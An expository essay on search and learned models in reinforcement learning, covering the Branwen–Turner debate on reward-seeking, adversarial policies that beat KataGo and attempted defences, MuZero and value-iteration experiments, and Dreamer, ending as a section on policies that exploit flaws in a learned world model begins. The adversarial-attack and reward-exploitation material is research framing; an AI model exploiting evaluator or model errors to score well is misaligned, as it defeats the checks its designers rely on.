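In his answer on the same page, Branwen argued that a training method doesn't determine what the trained system does. In his example, only the left of two levers pays. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the payment moves to the right one. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn from the same rule to notice the change. It switches levers after perhaps five failures, with no further change to its weights. So a model-free update rule can produce a system that tracks reward, and a planner's decisions can be copied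 into a network that only follows habits. The example refutes the strong claim that policy gradients never produce a reward-seeking system, though Turner had allowed that reward can become an agent's target. It doesn't show whether the second network would pass Turner's test, because the task consists only of pulling the lever that pays.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In one of these exchanges, another commenter cited attacks on the Go program KataGo as evidence that learned values can be badly wrong even in a well-defined game. Branwen doubted that the attacks were relevant, since model-free programs tend to be even easier to attack. But the attacks are a good test of whether search removes a network's errors, because the researchers could vary the amount of search without changing the network.

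In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which is trained like AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. In their method, called victim-play, the new program (the adversary) played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Like AlphaZero, the adversary used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and then versions that used more and more search.

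Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo's training rules gave it no points for areas that still contained stray enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. KataGo's network had therefore passed in a position that it had won by ordinary convention but lost under the rule that determined its reward. This is about as close as Go comes to the separation that Turner's test requires, though the network may have misjudged the score. With only eight visits of search per move (a visit is one of AlphaZero's simulations), KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%. The rate rose back to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search as well as its network.

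Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing in such positions, which completely defeated the first adversary, so they trained another. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. Against KataGo without the rule on passing, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 41 of 50 games (82%) when KataGo used a million visits, and 36 of 50 (72%) when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The difference between the last two results could easily be chance, but the fall from 97% is real. The adversary used only 600 visits, and it loses to human amateurs.

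Search therefore removed some of the errors, but far too slowly to be a practical remedy. In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, he beat a highly ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games on a public server, and he also won against KataGo searching 100,000 visits per move. Timbers and colleagues had earlier trained a similar opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move.

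The losses don't show that KataGo was pursuing something other than a win. A player that cared only about winning would make the same moves if it shared KataGo's estimates, and Branwen had already objected that mistakes about how to get a reward are no evidence against seeking it. Turner's description, in which the program pursues whatever its evaluator rates highly, predicts those moves equally well. The losses are evidence against the idea that a realistic amount of search makes the evaluator's errors unimportant.

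### Attempts to build a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

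In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks that had trained on more positions of this kind, along with two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional design caused the weakness because it led the network to learn a local way of judging whether stones were safe, which failed for large groups.

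| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 KataGo, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 KataGo, trained on attack positions | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 KataGo, with further attack positions | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
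| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer version | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

All the attacks in the table capture some form of ring. The transformer version also failed, so convolution was probably not to blame. The nine-round defence taught KataGo to beat each adversary it had faced, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, still beat it at 512 visits. The variations look trivial to a human player, since the right answer to nearly all of them is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

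Tseng and colleagues also tested whether a program can correct its own mistakes with more search. They measured how quickly its results against a given adversary improve as its search increases, and compared this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By this measure, none of the defended programs did well against the strongest adversaries, though they did against some others, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. A separate attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture, won 91% of games at 512 visits and also worked less well against deeper search.

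Branwen offered an explanation for such failures in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on the Alignment Forum. The attacks might delay the collapse until it lies beyond what the network can recognise, and the network might rate the moves leading to it so low that the search would need an enormous number of visits to find them. AlphaZero's selection formula shows how fast that number can grow. A move with prior $P$ gets its first visit roughly when $cP\sqrt{N}$ exceeds the amount by which the search rates it below the best move. With $c=5$, a prior of 0.001 and a difference of 0.5, that takes

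$$N\approx\left(\frac{0.5}{5\times 0.001}\right)^2=10{,}000$$

visits. If the opponent needs two such moves, the position before the second must itself collect 10,000 visits, which requires about $10^{12}$ at the start of the search. (KataGo's formula differs in its details, so this shows only how steeply the cost rises.) Branwen had in mind the two-stone trick and the separately trained adversary from the table, but those are the attacks against which a moderate increase in search helped most. His explanation fits the other ring attacks better, since some of them still worked at 65,536 visits and one at ten million.

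Finished games can correct the network's estimate of a position only if positions of that kind occur in them, which also limits Branwen's argument that the whole training loop eventually corrects the network. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so a player that misjudges the danger to its ring faces an opponent that misses the chance to capture it. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause of the weakness, though they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor without correcting the error. It began to improve when people wrote the missing positions by hand and added them to the training games.

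## MuZero, and what remains when search is removed from training

KataGo's search used the exact rules of Go, so its errors came from the network's evaluation of positions. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches without being given the rules. It learns from experience to predict the results of its actions, which lets it tackle tasks that have no ready-made simulator, but mistakes in those predictions add a second source of error to the search. Hamrick and colleagues examined MuZero's components to find out how much search contributes to learning, and in which part of the training loop.

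### A model of reward, value and policy

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the program from three functions and train them together. The representation function $e$ turns what the program has observed, such as a board or the last 32 images on a screen, into a block of numbers, the hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position:

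$$s^0=e(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

To look three moves ahead, the program computes $s^0$ once and then applies $g$ three times, each time with the next move it is considering. Otherwise the tree search is much like AlphaZero's, extended to single-player games and to rewards given before the game ends. The search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

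For training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has already played. It computes the hidden state at the start and feeds in the five actions that it actually took next. After each action it compares its three predictions with the record:

$$l=\sum_{k}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k},\mathbf{p}^k)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of search visits each move received at that point in the game, and $z$ is the value target. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, $z$ is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the value of the state that follows.

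Nothing in this loss compares the hidden state with the real next screen. The dynamics function learns only because a bad hidden state at step two leads to wrong rewards, values or move probabilities at step two or later. It can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect those three quantities. Google DeepMind (2020) compared this to knowing that an umbrella keeps you dry, which is more useful than modelling the individual raindrops.

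Branwen's description of the network as a cache depended on a growing search reaching finished games and their true results. MuZero's search never uses true results, which affect the program only through training. The search checks which moves are legal only at the root, can continue past the end of a game, and uses the network's predictions even there. With more simulations, it gets closer to the best play in its model, which may not be the best play in the game.

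The model also predicts the program's own behavior, since $\mathbf{p}^k$ estimates which move the search will recommend $k$ moves later. But this is still lookahead in the task, because it concerns later moves in the same game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. It also outscored R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free, in 42 of 57 Atari games. A variant that plays fewer games searches stored games again with the latest network to give old moves better training targets. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, the variant's median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best model-free program with the same amount of experience.

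The benefit of searching longer after training depended on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and kept pace with a version of AlphaZero that searched with the real rules. In Atari, the gain was small and stopped at about 100 simulations. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had already learned the improvements that search could provide.

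### How far the model can be trusted

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures stayed sharp for several imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared much sooner. Training covered only five steps, and beyond those the predictions drifted far from the real game in Atari but stayed roughly accurate in the board games. MuZero still played well, which the paper attributes to search correcting many of the errors, although very large search trees made it play worse.

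A blurred picture may not matter if the model still predicts the right rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested those predictions on three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The predictions were nearly exact for short sequences, but the error grew with length, even for actions that the program itself would have chosen. The error was also larger for sequences the program was less likely to choose, as one would expect from a model trained only on games the program played.

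That is a problem for a planner, because planning is meant to find good actions that the policy would have missed. To see how much it matters, He and colleagues ran the search with the policy network's priors and with the same prior for every action. They also replaced the learned values with random play inside the model, so that the value network couldn't make up for a bad model. With equal priors, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

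Search guided by the policy network's priors did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with what the true dynamics allowed. In Breakout, it never beat the policy with any number of simulations. He and colleagues also confirmed that in Cart Pole the priors steered the search towards sequences on which the model made smaller errors.

The network's priors therefore serve an additional purpose in MuZero. In AlphaZero, which searches with exact rules, penalizing departures from the priors mainly saves simulations. MuZero searches with a learned model, so the penalty also keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding new plans. However, the search they tested did not use MuZero's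 value network, and the complete MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training on all three tasks.

### Search in one part of the loop at a time

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with a model-free method on Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and amount of training the same, but removed search and trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. This version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. But the switch simultaneously changed the training objective, how the program chose its moves during training, and how it played afterwards.

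Hamrick and colleagues varied these uses of search separately. Their baseline calculated its policy targets by looking one step ahead in the learned model, and it took its moves straight from the policy network. They then used a full tree search to calculate the targets, to choose the moves during training, or to do both. Using it for both, and also to choose the moves in the test, gives ordinary MuZero. The moves chosen in training determine which situations the program learns from.

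The experiments covered eight tasks. Three were simulated control problems: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a smaller version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9×9 Go. Each version ran ten times on each task. Scores were scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero, which searches both in training and at test time, gets 100. The one-step baseline had a median score of 46.7, and the versions in between scored as follows.

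| Task | Search for targets only | Search for choosing training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

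Search raised the median by about 22 points when it was used to compute the targets and by about 20 when it was used to choose the moves. Using it for both raised the median by about 44, and a statistical test found no sign that either effect depended on the other, so the two seem to contribute separately. Search therefore helps train AlphaZero about as much by producing better games as by providing targets.

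The medians hide large differences between tasks. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, better training moves didn't help without better targets. In Acrobot, using search only to compute targets achieved nothing. This was partly because the model was poor, since that version did earn some reward once Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct its observations. In two of the simpler games, using search only to choose training moves worked slightly better than full MuZero.

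Search at test time added little except in Acrobot and Go. In Acrobot, MuZero reached only a third of its full score without search. In Go, it won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, with search and 40% with the policy network alone.

The baseline that scored 46.7 still used some lookahead, because it compared actions one step ahead in its model. So it covered nearly half the distance from an untrained network to MuZero without searching more than one step ahead. Hamrick and colleagues note that a model-free method could make the same comparison with a function that estimates the value of each action.

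### How much depth, and how many simulations

Hamrick and colleagues also limited search depth during training to one, two, three or five steps, while keeping the number of simulations fixed, and then tested the policy network on its own. In most tasks the depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, two steps were enough for what they call "reasonable performance". Deeper search still produced a better policy in Go, where the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search tended to produce a worse policy.

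The number of simulations mattered more. MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman well with as few as two per move. More simulations improved results on every task, but on many tasks, using too many during training made results worse. Adding search after training also had limits. With 625 simulations per move, the finished programs scored a median of 4.7 points below ordinary MuZero. Searching with the real simulator more than doubled the score in Ms. Pacman, but the simulator revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would turn dangerous again. Across all the tasks, using the real simulator added only about 2 points.

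The policy network was essential even when the model was perfect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without consulting the policy, and then picked the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with both the learned model and the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, but the result was far worse than following the policy network without search.

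The simulator was exact, so the errors must have come from the value network. Its training had rarely included the situations that follow unlikely actions, so it valued some of them much too highly, and a search that takes the maximum picks those. In MuZero, the policy network therefore protects the search from value errors as well as the model errors that He and colleagues found.

### What depth does in theory

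The mathematical case for deeper lookahead starts from policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between calculating how good the current policy is in every situation and changing the policy to take the action that looks best according to those values. Ordinary policy iteration looks one action ahead. A version with $h$-step lookahead considers every sequence of $h$ actions, adds up the rewards along the way and the value of the situation at the end, and takes the first action of the best sequence. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward $k$ steps away count $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one.

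Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, proved how fast this version improves when its values are exact. Let $v^*(s)$ be the best achievable value in situation $s$ and $v_k(s)$ the value of the policy after $k$ iterations. Then

$$\max_s\,|v^*(s)-v_{k+1}(s)|\;\le\;\gamma^h\,\max_s\,|v^*(s)-v_k(s)|$$

The lookahead gets the first $h$ rewards right and uses the old values only for later rewards. The discount multiplies those values, and any errors in them, by $\gamma^h$. With $\gamma=0.9$, each iteration leaves at most 90% of the error with one-step lookahead and at most 59% with five-step lookahead. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of the original takes 44 iterations with one-step lookahead and 9 with five-step lookahead.

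However, each of those 9 iterations takes far more computation. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* gives the computation needed to search a full tree as the number of actions raised to the power $h$. With seven actions, looking one step ahead means examining 7 outcomes, and looking five steps ahead means examining 16,807. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) suggests Monte Carlo tree search as a way to avoid this growth, since it examines only a sample of the tree.

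Repeated one-step backups can achieve the same effect as a deeper lookahead, but the program has to visit every situation. A one-step backup replaces the value of a situation with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. If a program sweeps through every situation this way twice, the second sweep uses values that already take one step into account. Five sweeps give exactly the values that a five-step lookahead would calculate from the same starting values, and leave at most 0.59 of the original error.

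Guarantees like these can fail when the values are not exact. Practical programs evaluate a new policy only partially, by following it for $m$ steps and using the old values after that. In *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Efroni, Dalal and colleagues showed that with a lookahead deeper than one step, this changes the factor to $\gamma^m+\gamma^h$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $m=1$ and $h=5$, that is 0.9 + 0.59 = 1.49, so an iteration can make the error larger. They constructed a four-state example in which this happens. It can't happen with ordinary one-step lookahead. They bring the factor back to $\gamma^h$ by starting the evaluation from the improved values that the search has already computed inside its tree. MuZero does something similar in Atari, where the value target ends in the search's estimate.

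Networks add their own errors. For two-player games, Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, derived a bound in which the errors of each round are divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the values can lower the final policy's value by 1.8 in the worst case. In a game whose results run from −1 to +1, the largest possible loss is 2, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

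### Self-play with one-step backups

Theory therefore gave little reason to expect that a network could learn a game well from repeated one-step backups alone. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tried it. Their program has a value network $V$ and no policy network. In position $s$ it makes each legal move $a$ according to the rules, evaluates the position $s_a$ that results, and calculates

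$$y(s)=\max_a\,\big[R(s,a)-\gamma V(s_a)\big]$$

$R$ is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. $V(s_a)$ has a minus sign because it is the value for the opponent, who moves next. The program stores the position with $y(s)$ as its target. It then usually plays the best move, but in training on the two main games it played a random one 30% of the time. After 128 moves in each of 128 parallel games, gradient descent moves the network's values towards the stored targets, and the next round begins.

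Suppose the network starts with a value of 0 for everything, $\gamma$ is 1, and the updates are exact. In position D the player to move can win at once. In C every move leads to D, in B there is a move to C, and in A every move leads to B.

| Position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

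After the fourth round, the value of A is correctly a loss for the player to move, although the loss is four moves away and no calculation went further than the next position. Each round moved the result back by one move, just as the one-step learner in the Dyna maze extended its knowledge by one square per run. A game of Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so 42 exact rounds over all its positions would solve it. A network that sees only a sample of the game's over four trillion positions needs many more rounds, but results move back in the same way.

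A network's values can therefore reflect events forty moves away even though no part of the training looked forty moves ahead. The loop does not look ahead over its own updates either. The −1 for position A depends on the value B received in round three, but that value was not chosen for its effect on A.

By Sutton and Barto's definition, the program still plans during training, though only one move ahead, because it uses the rules to predict the result of each move before choosing one.

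### Results against perfect play

Boige and colleagues chose Connect Four and 7×7 Hex because perfect solvers exist for both, which let them measure errors exactly as well as compare programs with each other. They compared the one-step program with their own version of AlphaZero, which used the same network with an added policy output and trained on the same number of positions. They trained this AlphaZero with five search budgets, from 32 to 512 simulations per move.

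The value error is the average distance between the network's value and the true value. Regret is the average amount by which the chosen move lowers the guaranteed result. The error rate is the share of games against the perfect solver in which the program did worse than the opening position allowed.

| Measure | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | lower than AlphaZero at every budget | lower than AlphaZero at every budget |
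| Regret | close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | lower than AlphaZero at every budget |
| Error rate | close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | lower than AlphaZero at every budget |
| Average score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 | +0.38 |
| Network evaluations per move | at most 7, against 512 | at most 49, against 512 |
| Training time | about 2 hours, against 3 hours to 2 days | about 20 hours, against 20 hours to 4 days |

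The average score counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Hex has no draws, so +0.38 means the one-step program won about 69% of the games. The training times come from a mixture of machines, so they are only a rough guide. The Hex solver plays at random once it is losing, which makes that test easier for both programs.

An independently written AlphaZero program for Connect Four, trained with 600 simulations per move, performed about as well as their strongest version. This check matters because an AlphaZero baseline is easy to get wrong, and a weak one would explain the whole result.

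The comparison doesn't isolate search, because the two programs also learn their values from different targets. AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game, which reflects any later mistakes by either side. If a player loses from a won position, that position gets a −1. The one-step target takes the best move available, so a later blunder doesn't count against an earlier position. That alone could account for much of the difference in value error, and an AlphaZero with different value targets might eliminate the difference.

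Boige and colleagues also ran AlphaZero's search with the one-step program's values and AlphaZero's own policy network. This lowered the error rate at every search budget in both games. The one-step program's values were again more accurate in artificial games where the true values were known. Its advantage in choosing moves was smaller in long games with only two options per move, because the search could make up for inaccurate values.

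None of the 20 training runs on either main game became unstable. This is surprising because the method trains a network on its own estimates, using games that contain many random moves, and Sutton and Barto warn that this combination can make values grow without limit. Boige and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that taking turns may help. In a single-player task, choosing the maximum favours values that are too high, and the excess can build up from step to step. In a two-player game, a value that is too high for one player is too low for the other, so errors may partly cancel.

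The one-step program does well by picking the highest-valued move among all legal moves, even though the same method ruined MuZero's breadth-first search. The likely reason is that the one-step program also picks its moves this way in training. If it overrates a position, it tends to play into it, and the position then gets a new target. MuZero trained on moves already filtered by its policy network, so nothing corrected the values of the moves that were filtered out.

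### Larger games

Boige and colleagues compared the one-step program with MiniZero, a published AlphaZero program that runs 200 simulations per move, in Othello and 9×9 Go. The one-step program trained stably and kept improving, but remained weaker than MiniZero. It looks at every legal move once and can't spend more time on the promising ones. But when MiniZero's search used the one-step program's values, MiniZero became stronger in both games with the same number of simulations. The researchers conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning good values, but that their results don't make search unnecessary.

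Nobody has shown that this holds for chess or full-size Go. Perfect solvers exist only for small games, and in larger games, random exploration may never come across a rare but decisive strategy that a search would find.

The result seems to conflict with the 46.7 that Hamrick and colleagues measured for one-step lookahead, but the two programs differed in most other ways. The MuZero baseline had to learn its model and chose moves directly from its policy network, while Boige and colleagues' program had the exact rules and compared every legal move before playing. In 9×9 Go, the one game that both groups tested, the programs that searched during play beat those that didn't.

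## Dreamer: a policy trained on imagined futures

MuZero learns a model of its task and searches in it before every move. Dreamer also learns a model, but uses it only to train a policy, which acts without search. This kind of training goes back to Dyna, the architecture from the maze example, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990.

### Dyna: one algorithm for real and imagined steps

The main loop of an early version of Dyna, as described by Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, is short. The program first decides whether its next step will be real or hypothetical. It picks an action with its policy and gets the reward $r$ and the next situation either from the world or from its learned model. If the step was real, it also updates the model. In both cases it then calculates

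$$\delta=r+\gamma\,e(y)-e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the estimated value of the situation it left and $e(y)$ that of the situation it reached. A positive $\delta$ raises $e(x)$ and makes the action more likely, and a negative one does the reverse. With $e(x)=0.2$, $e(y)=0.9$, $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward, $\delta$ is 0.61, whether the program really moved from $x$ to $y$ or only looked up the move in its model.

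Sutton called the hypothetical part "relaxation planning". It looks at single actions and never at whole sequences, yet with enough repetition it gives the same result as an arbitrarily deep search, because each step passes a value back by one action. (The one-step Connect Four program relies on the same effect.)

### How Dreamer imagines

Dreamer does this with neural networks and camera images. The first version handled only continuous control, such as moving simulated joints, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, DreamerV3, which uses the same settings for every task. It trains a world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy) while it plays.

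The world model learns from recorded experience. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary of the codes and actions so far. The model predicts the next code from this summary alone, so it can keep predicting without real images. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the original image, which MuZero's model does not have to do.

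To train the policy, Dreamer starts from a recorded situation. The actor draws an action, the world model predicts what follows, the actor draws another action, and so on until the trajectory contains 16 states. Slightly simplified, the estimated return is

$$R=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{14}r_{15}+\gamma^{15}v_{16}$$

where the $r$ are predicted rewards and $v_{16}$ is the critic's estimate for the last state. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, so $\gamma^{15}$ is about 0.956. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the fifteen imagined ones would make up only about 4% of the return and the critic's estimate the other 96%. (Dreamer actually averages this with versions that stop earlier, which gives the critic still more weight.)

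Dreamer acts twenty times a second in the video game Minecraft, and each trajectory it imagines covers less than a second of play. An experienced human needs about twenty minutes to find a diamond. Most of Dreamer's ability to account for distant rewards therefore comes from the critic, which learns by passing values back from later states to earlier ones.

The actor learns with REINFORCE, using the critic's estimate as the baseline. In the two-move position from the first section, the policy gives move one a probability of 0.8. If move one loses and move two wins, the correct baseline is −0.6. When the actor samples move one in an imagined trajectory and the model predicts a loss, the update multiplies (0.2, −0.2) by −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4. At a step size of 1, this shifts the logits by (−0.08, +0.08) and lowers the probability of move one to about 0.77. A real loss would have produced the same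 shift. (Dreamer also scales down large returns and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy varied.) In the real game, the actor simply draws an action from its current probabilities.

### Results with and without imagination

In an earlier version of the same paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight groups. It beat PPO, a widely used model-free method, in every group. It also beat MuZero overall on the 57 Atari games, with a fraction of the computation, but MuZero scored more than twice as much in Ms. Pacman, one of the games in which Hamrick and colleagues had found search especially useful. When training was limited to two hours of game time, EfficientZero, which uses tree search, outscored Dreamer but had the advantage of resetting levels early.

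The best-known result is in Minecraft. The program received +1 for each of twelve milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond, and it had no human examples to copy. In each of ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. It was still unreliable at the end of training, when it found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 for three model-free methods, none of which found a diamond.

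These comparisons don't isolate the effect of imagination, because the programs differ in many other ways. The world model also helps by giving the actor a good description of the screen. Performance fell much more when Hafner and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping that description than when they stopped reward and value prediction from shaping it. So some of what Dreamer gains from its model may come from the description rather than from imagined futures.

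*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which allows a better comparison. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. A policy first learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the model, without playing the real game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. (The diamond rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's, because DreamerV3 had shorter episodes and simpler controls.) After practising in the model, the policy consistently succeeded more often and reached milestones sooner than it had after imitation alone, with the largest gains on the hardest milestones.

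Dreamer 4 is the latest version. Its inventor, Danijar Hafner, has since left Google DeepMind and now heads Embo, a robotics company.

### Simulation without a choice between plans

In a sense, Dreamer learns from the future. If a robot's model predicts that stepping off a ledge will lead to a fall, training on that prediction can change the policy's weights so that the robot is less likely to take the step, even if it has never fallen from that ledge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an update made with a learned model a "planning update". Dreamer's training on imagined futures also counts as background planning under Sutton and Barto's broad definition.

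On the other side, the update rule treats an imagined reward exactly as it would a real one, and it would work the same way on recorded experience. If practising in a simulation were enough to give training foresight, every program that learned an Atari game in an emulator would have it too. This objection goes a little too far, because the emulator is the Atari program's actual task, while Dreamer's model predicts a separate task and can be wrong. The loop does contain prediction, but it happens before the update.

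A more serious objection is that Dreamer, unlike a planner, never chooses between predicted futures. Its actor picks an action, and the world model then predicts what follows. If the result is better than the critic's estimate, the action becomes more likely. This compares the action with the policy's average without requiring the program to try the alternatives from the same state. Dreamer compares actions with each other only over many trajectories, as model-free learning does.

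How much would direct comparison add? Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar (2026), in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces*, built a variant of DreamerV3 called HYLI that makes such comparisons. It is for tasks in which a program must choose both a type of action and its details, such as whether to kick or shoot a football and where to aim. At every imagined state, HYLI tries each type of action for one step in the model (or a selection, if there are more than 16) and calculates

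$$V_j=\hat r_j+\gamma\,\hat c_j\,v_j$$

for action type $j$, where $\hat r_j$ is the predicted reward, $\hat c_j$ the predicted probability that the episode continues, and $v_j$ the critic's estimate for the next state. The update then shifts probability towards the types with higher values, including ones that the policy rarely samples. The trajectory itself continues with the sampled action, so the program builds no tree.

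In a football task, adding the comparison raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 16, and cut the experience needed to reach a good score from 87,500 steps to 63,500. In a harder version, two of five training runs got stuck at a low success rate without the comparison, while all five got above 50% with it. The gain is useful but modest, and drawing more training data from successful episodes helped more.

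Cilan and colleagues also compared HYLI with DLPA, a planner that runs thousands of candidate sequences through its model before each action. DLPA needed the least experience on five of the seven tasks, although some of its runs never learned the two football tasks. HYLI chose actions 67 times faster. Both use predictions from a learned model, but HYLI makes its comparisons during training, when there is time.

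For details of an action such as the aim, HYLI works back through the world model to calculate how a small change would affect the predicted return. This comes closer to evaluating alternatives than REINFORCE does, but only for alternatives very near the one sampled. Cilan and colleagues say DreamerV3 uses this technique too, but the published description of DreamerV3 gives REINFORCE for all its actions.

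A world model can also guide a policy without producing any experience. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave a coding agent the source code of various games and control tasks and asked it to write a program that would play them. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and for some tasks the agent needed no trial runs. The language model works out from the rules what a good policy should do, whereas no component of Dreamer reasons about the rules, and its policy improves only through repeated practice.

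### Cheating in a dream

A policy trained in a model learns to do well in the model, but it can do much worse in the real environment. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They used a task based on the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Their world model learned from recordings of random play to predict the next frame in compressed form and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

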